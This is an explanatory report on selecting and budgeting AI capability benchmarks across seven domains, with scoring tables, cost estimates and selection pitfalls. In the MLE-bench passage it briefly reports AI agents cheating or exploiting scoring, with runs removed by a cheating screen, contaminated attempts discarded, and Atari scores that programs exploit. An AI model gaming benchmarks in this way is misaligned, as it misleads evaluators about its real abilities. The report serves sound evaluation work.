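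A single index is still useful for roughly sorting systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but it also describes a second pattern, common in Claude models at the time, of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics. An index is least reliable at the top, where people pay most attention. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the same leaderboard, and the leader changed in 38% of them. The model that led on the plain average ranked 441st in mathematics.

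## A worked selection from seven candidate domains

Evaluators usually have to choose domains with too little money and no candidate that does well on every criterion. This example uses seven candidates: 50 Atari games, recent programming contests, the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench, the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, forecasting questions like those in ForecastBench, the unsolved mathematical problems that Epoch AI collects, and the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, which researchers built to test AI.

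Each candidate gets a score from 0 to 3 on six criteria, where 3 is best, so a cheap test scores high on cost. The scores are the author's judgements, and another evaluator could reasonably change many of them by a point.

### What the tests cost

GDPval, which is not one of the seven candidates, shows how much time expert grading can take. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison, one person working 40 hours a week would need almost a year to grade one model.

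An hour per comparison is too low, though. Experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, which costs $86 at the median wages for their occupations. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000. Later comparisons on the same task are probably quicker, so the cost is likely between $94,000 (1,980 hours at the same wages) and $170,000. Experts with 14 years' experience also earn more than the median, which would raise both figures.

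Much of this spending adds little precision, because nine comparisons on one task tend to give similar results. If they correlate at 0.5, the formula for correlated tests shows that cutting nine comparisons per task to three would widen the margin of error by only about 10% and save two thirds of the grading cost. An evaluator with money to spare should therefore add tasks before adding graders.

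MLE-bench has automatic scoring, so the cost is in running the agent. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) ran all 75 contests once with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.8. The model fees came to $38,370, compared with $3,054 for their own system, PRAXIST, which used a cheaper DeepSeek model. The 2024 agent that Chan and colleagues tested used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per run, which would cost about $1,620 at Anthropic's listed prices for Claude Fable 5.2. The same benchmark can therefore cost 20 times as much with one agent as with another, and the evaluator has to budget for the expensive one. These figures exclude graphics processor time, which Chan and colleagues put at 1,800 hours per run.

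Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects private for scoring. Three evaluators take 11.4 minutes each per project, so judging one system takes 131 hours and costs about $6,200 at the hourly rate from GDPval. If the agent spends the full $150 per project that Claude Fable 5 was allowed, model fees add $34,500, bringing the total to about $40,700. Judging may have become slower since 2025, when most of the work was plainly unacceptable. At 20 minutes per judgement, the limit Mazeika and colleagues set, judging alone would cost about $10,900.

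A single open-world test is cheaper than either benchmark, but it covers only one task. The iPhone app cost about $1,000. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* allowed $3,000 in model fees per paper. It also needed two pilot runs and a check with another company's model, so an evaluator planning a similar test should allow for five runs, or $15,000, plus days of an expert's time. Costs vary widely between tasks. Kapoor and colleagues describe a rebuilt web framework that cost $1,100 and the C compiler that cost about $20,000. Running a test as expensive as the compiler 240 times would cost $4.8 million.

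The remaining costs are rough guesses, except the mathematics allowance, which uses the $3,000 limit from the research experiment. A cost below $5,000 per system scores 3, one below $20,000 scores 2, one up to $100,000 scores 1, and anything higher scores 0.

### The scores

| Candidate | Complexity | Objective metric | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 1: varied games, but one screen and one joystick | 2: exact scores, which some programs exploit | 3: game makers chose the scoring |
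| Programming contests | 1: hard problems, stated in full | 3: software scores every entry | 3: organisers wrote them for people |
| Kaggle competitions | 2: long projects, but clean data and a given goal | 3: hidden answers decide the score | 2: outside contests, often with rebuilt test sets |
| Freelance projects | 3: real jobs in many fields and file formats | 1: evaluators agree only moderately | 2: real jobs and prices, but the researchers' own evaluators |
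| Forecasting | 2: incomplete information, but nothing to build or negotiate | 3: events settle each question | 3: outcomes don't depend on researchers |
| Unsolved mathematics | 1: very long, but closed and exactly stated | 2: a program can check a solution, but not partial progress | 3: mathematicians wanted the answers anyway |
| Puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | 1: unknown rules in small, closed worlds | 3: software counts the moves | 0: researchers made the games and the scoring |

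| Candidate | Room above the best score | Resistance to leakage | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 1: specialist programs do well, general models less so | 0: the games have been public for decades | 3: $1,000 (50 games at $20) |
| Programming contests | 1: AI has beaten the best human finalists | 2: new problems in a familiar style | 3: $2,000 (10 contests at $200) |
| Kaggle competitions | 1: medals in up to 80% of contests | 1: winning solutions are online | 1: $38,370 (reported run) |
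| Freelance projects | 3: the best system fails 59% of projects | 2: private projects, but a kind of work developers can train on | 1: $40,700 (calculated above) |
| Forecasting | 2: best index about 77 out of 100, with an unknown limit | 3: the answers don't exist yet | 2: $5,000 (500 questions at $10) |
| Unsolved mathematics | 3: many problems remain | 3: no answer exists to leak | 1: $30,000 (10 problems at $3,000) |
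| Puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | 1: 100% on one set-up, 81% on the other | 2: private games, but developers can imitate the style | 2: $5,500 (55 games at $100) |

Some of these scores could easily have been different. Kaggle gets 1 for resistance to leakage because the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make them harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed (8.4% against 8.5%). But an early GPT-4 model could reproduce rows of data from one well-known Kaggle contest. In the 2026 runs, a screen for severe cheating left five of Claude Code's contests without a score, and PRAXIST's developers discarded 90,423 of its attempts because they came from contaminated lines of work.

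PRAXIST's 80% medal rate is probably inflated too, because its developers reported, for each contest, the highest-scoring attempt that passed their own integrity check. No live entrant could do that. Kaggle may therefore have a little more room for improvement than the score suggests.

The score for programming contests applies only if the evaluator uses contests held after the models' training ended. With older contests, the rating for resistance to leakage would drop to 0 or 1.

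### Why a total can hide a fatal fault

The six scores add up to 15 for forecasting, 13 each for unsolved mathematics and programming contests, 12 for freelance projects, 10 each for Atari and Kaggle, and 9 for the puzzle games. Programming contests rank above freelance projects because they are cheap and easy to score. But AI has already beaten the best finalists, so an evaluator tracking progress over the next five years could see nearly the same result for most of that time.

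Suppose a test scores 3 on five criteria but 0 on resistance to leakage, because its answers are on the web. Its total is 15, level with forecasting at the top of the list, yet a system that had memorised the answers would get full marks, however realistic and inexpensive the test was. Like a mean across domains, a total lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable for some pairs of criteria, since a slightly more expensive test may be worth it for more realism, but not for others.

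The alternative is to set a minimum on each criterion. Requiring a score of at least 1 on every criterion removes Atari, because of leakage, and the puzzle games, because researchers made everything in them, and keeps the other five domains.

Minimums also have problems, because a single misjudged score can exclude a good domain and strict minimums leave very few to choose from. Requiring at least 2 on all six criteria would leave only forecasting, and forecasting well is not enough to show that a system is generally capable. The right minimum also depends on the purpose of the test. It matters a great deal that the puzzle games came from researchers if the test is meant to support a claim about real work, but much less if it is meant to compare how fast two models learn new rules.

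A sensible procedure is to set minimums only on criteria where a low score would make the test unfit for its purpose, then choose by total score if the budget won't cover all the domains that meet them. The totals should leave out cost, because the budget already accounts for it and counting it twice would favour cheap tests.

### Three sets for $100,000 each

| Purpose | Requirements | Chosen set | Cost |
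|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress over years | At least 2 for room and for resistance to leakage | Freelance projects, forecasting, unsolved mathematics | $75,700 for one system a year |
| Comparing two models now | 3 for an objective metric, and results within a month | Programming contests, Kaggle, puzzle games | $91,740 for two systems |
| Early warning of a new ability | 3 for room | Some freelance projects, unsolved mathematics, open-world tests | About $71,500 for one system |

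**Tracking progress.** The three domains cost $40,700, $5,000 and $30,000, which leaves $24,300 a year to update the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 samples from freelancers and used 207 in their benchmark, at a cost of about $109 per usable project, not counting staff time. Replacing 70 projects a year would cost about $7,600. Running last year's best system on the new projects would cost about $12,400 more and show whether a change in the score came from better systems or from easier projects.

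The budget doesn't cover a regular panel of superforecasters. The evaluator can use the market price as a reference on market questions, since it is free and always up to date.

**Comparing two models.** Forecasting has the highest total, but it is unsuitable here because many of its questions take months to settle. The table has no column for speed, so an evaluator who chose by the totals would have discovered the delay only after paying for the test.

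Kaggle suits this purpose better than its total suggests. Rebuilt test sets make it hard to compare an agent with the people on the original leaderboard, but two models can still be compared on the same rebuilt set. Medal counts are a coarse measure for this. PRAXIST won 60 medals and Claude Code won 55, and that lead isn't statistically significant even if PRAXIST medaled in every contest where Claude Code did. Counting the contests in which each model got the better raw score is more informative. With 75 contests and no ties, one model would have to win at least 47 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

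The puzzle games are useful here because the two models can play under identical rules if the evaluator uses the standard set-up. On the adapted set-up, both models might score close to 100%.

If the evaluator wants to know which model does paid work better, this set isn't enough, and they need freelance projects despite the inconsistent judging. Judges can compare the two models' work directly, as they do for the index's Elo ratings, which takes 17.4 minutes per judgement. That makes 200 hours of judging, at about $9,500. Together with $69,000 in model fees, this would use nearly 80% of the budget.

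For **early warning**, the evaluator wants to know whether a system can ever do something, so repeated attempts at the hardest tasks are more useful than a representative average. The evaluator could take 50 freelance projects that every earlier system failed and let the new system try each one three times, which would cost about $26,500, including judging. If the system has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 150 attempts is over 99.9%. The evaluator shouldn't publish the result as an automation rate, or next to one, because the sample contains only projects that earlier systems failed.

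False alarms matter more in this design. If evaluators wrongly accepted 1% of bad work, 150 failed attempts would produce one or two apparent successes. Mazeika and colleagues check every AI result that evaluators marked as successful, and an early-warning test needs the same check. About $28,500 of the budget remains to pay for these checks and for the experts who review the open-world tests.

Open-world tests aren't among the seven candidates, because each is a single task and not a domain, but they suit this purpose well. The evaluator should write down what people expect before running one, since it would otherwise be hard to tell afterwards whether the result was surprising. In the AI research experiment, the median estimate of twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They gave a 60% chance that the original researchers would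 find something of interest in it. Neither paper earned a weak acceptance, but the original researchers did find something of interest.

### Changing the weights

The next table leaves out cost and adds up the other five scores, first with equal weights and then with each criterion in turn given triple weight.

| Weighting | Forecasting | Unsolved mathematics | Freelance | Contests | Kaggle | Atari | Puzzles |
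|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Complexity × 3 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Objective metric × 3 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Outside standard × 3 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Room × 3 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Resistance to leakage × 3 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 7 | 11 |

Forecasting and unsolved mathematics stay in the top three throughout. Freelance projects lose third place to programming contests once the objective metric counts more than one and a half times as much as each other criterion. With equal weights, freelance projects lead programming contests by only one point, so one changed judgement could close the gap.

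Forecasting scores at least as high as programming contests, Kaggle, Atari and the puzzle games on all five criteria. No choice of weights can put any of those four ahead of it, so there is no point arguing about weights when choosing the single best domain. The weights still matter when choosing a set of three or four.

The totals also don't reflect what each domain tests. Forecasting and mathematics lead under most weightings, but neither involves making a video, laying out a floor plan or dealing with a messy folder of files. Freelance projects are the only candidate that covers most of those things, which is a good reason to keep them in a set meant to support a claim about general ability, even under a weighting where a one-point difference puts them fifth.

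### Signs that a selection has gone wrong

- The evaluator set the weights or minimums after seeing which system they favoured.
- Two people fill in the scoring table separately and often differ by two points or more. The criteria are then too vague to use.
- A domain is in the set mainly because it is cheap.
- Every domain uses the same kind of grader, so one fault in the grader could affect all the scores.
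- The cost per run rises until the evaluator can afford to test only a few companies' systems, or only one run of each.
- The cheating screen throws out a growing share of attempts. The remaining scores then depend more and more on how good the screen is.
- The leading systems stay within each other's margins of error for several releases, while people who use them notice clear differences.
- No plausible result would change what anyone does.
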